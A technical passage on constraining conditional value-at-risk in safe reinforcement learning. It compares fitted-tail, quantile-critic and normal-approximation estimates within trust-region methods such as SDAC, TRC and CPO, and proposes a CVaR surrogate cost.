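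The shape estimate is $\xi=\tfrac12(1-\bar Y^2/S^2)$, which is always below $\tfrac12$. The fitted tail therefore always has finite variance, even when the true tail does not. The estimate is also undefined when all excesses are equal, as they would be if every collision had the same cost.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on hedging a stock option when the stock price occasionally jumps, with $\alpha=0.001$. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, it barely differed from training on the sampled CVaR. The average loss was the same, and the 95th percentiles were 6.1 and 6.2. On 3,000 paths whose option payoff lay in the top 0.1%, the fitted tail reduced the average loss from 17.5 to 10.0. That is a large improvement, but those paths were selected by the market's moves rather than by the policy's own worst losses. Across four training runs of each kind, both objectives reached a similar CVaR,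 and the fitted tail mainly reached it faster and with less variation between runs.

This method can't be used directly on a robot, because it needs each simulated loss to be a differentiable function of the policy's parameters. A trust-region version seems possible, though. With the threshold $u$ fixed, the estimate depends on three expectations: the probability of exceeding $u$, the average excess and the average squared excess. If the state includes past costs, CPO's surrogate can predict all three.

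### SDAC learns a distribution but constrains two moments

SDAC, the trust-region method by Kim and colleagues, trains critics to predict quantiles of the cost return. To build a training target, the method takes the target distribution from the next step, discounts it, shifts it by the observed cost and mixes it with the critic's one-step prediction. It then compresses the mixture to a fixed number of quantiles. Kim and colleagues prove that the exact version of this procedure converges to the true distribution.

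The constraint then uses only the mean and second moment of the quantiles the critics have learned, so SDAC has the same shape error as TRC. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that $\mu+k\sigma$ is not a coherent risk measure and that limiting it may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. They suggest constraining the true CVaR, but warn that the auxiliary variable this requires can destabilize training.

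The quantiles also introduce a small error in the moments. Storing an exponential cost as 32 quantiles lowers its standard deviation by about 5%, because the top quantile can't represent the outcomes beyond it. A CVaR taken directly from so few quantiles is also coarse. Tetteh and Fleming use 32 in one of their critics, so $\alpha=0.01$ would leave a single quantile in the tail. For the exponential cost, that quantile is 4.2, while the true CVaR is 5.6.

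A critic that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate in the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that if a critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of $\delta$, the error in its CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt\alpha$. This bound is $3.2\,\delta$ at $\alpha=0.1$ and $10\,\delta$ at $\alpha=0.01$.

Oversampling high-cost steps can bias the critic. Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each training batch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest costs. If the rest of the batch is a uniform sample, those steps make up 32.5% of the training data instead of 10%. Unless the loss corrects for the sampling, an action with a one-in-ten chance of a cost then appears to have about a one-in-three chance.

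### A CVaR surrogate with no assumed shape

Adding past costs to the state makes it possible to constrain the CVaR itself in a trust region. Choose a level $\nu$, and let $y_t$ be the discounted cost accumulated before step $t$. Charge each step

$$\tilde c_t=\gamma^{-t}\left[\max(y_{t+1}-\nu,0)-\max(y_t-\nu,0)\right].$$

This charge is zero until the accumulated cost passes $\nu$, and it never exceeds the original cost $c_t$. Its discounted sum over the episode is $\max(C_\pi-\nu,0)$. By the minimization formula for CVaR, the CVaR stays within the limit if

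$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\tilde c_t\right]\le\alpha(d-\nu).$$

This is an ordinary CPO constraint with a different cost and limit, so CPO's surrogate is correct to first order and its bound applies. With $d=2.5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\nu=2$, the average excess over 2 must stay below 0.05.

The level $\nu$ is the auxiliary variable that Kim and colleagues worry about. Here every value of $\nu$ gives an upper bound on the CVaR, so a bad choice makes the constraint stricter than necessary but can't make an unsafe policy look safe. Setting $\nu$ to the current policy's $1-\alpha$ quantile before each update makes the bound exact for that policy.

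None of the trust-region methods described here uses this approach, so how well it would train is unknown. The obvious difficulty is that most episodes never pass $\nu$, which leaves the critic little to learn from.

### Ten tail episodes against a hundred

Kim and Oh chose the normal formula partly because they considered sampling the CVaR too expensive to compute. In a trust-region method, the scarcer resource is data. At $\alpha=0.1$, 100 episodes contain ten tail observations, while the mean and variance use all 100. How much this advantage is worth depends on the distribution. The standard errors below are large-sample approximations for 100 episodes:

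| Cost | True CVaR at α = 0.1 | Standard error, average of the worst ten | Standard error, normal formula | Shape error, normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 5, standard deviation 1 | 6.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.30 | 0.44 | 0.33 | −0.55 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 3.23 | 0.67 | infinite | −0.21 |

Even when costs are normally distributed, the formula reduces the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy by only about a third. For exponential costs, the error from assuming a normal shape outweighs the benefit of lower variance beyond about 28 episodes. For the Pareto cost, the advantage disappears because the variance of a sample variance depends on the fourth moment, which is infinite here. A single extreme episode can then dominate the estimated standard deviation.

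The larger multiplier does not reduce sampling noise, because it also multiplies the error in $\sigma$. For exponential costs, $\mu+3\sigma$ has a standard error of 0.50, slightly higher than that of the average of the worst ten.

The normal formula's advantage over sampling is much larger at small tail fractions. At $\alpha=0.01$ and with normal costs, sampling needs 4.6 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. But the shape error is also largest at small tail fractions. For exponential costs at the same $\alpha$, the formula's estimate is 35% too low however much data there is. A fitted tail is most useful in this range, provided that several dozen episodes exceed the threshold.

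Off-policy TRC gathers 1,000 new steps per update, which is one full episode in the navigation benchmark, and no method can measure a tail from one episode. Pooling the new episodes from the last 30 updates would give a sampled CVaR enough data to match the normal formula on exponential costs, but the data would come from 30 slightly different policies.
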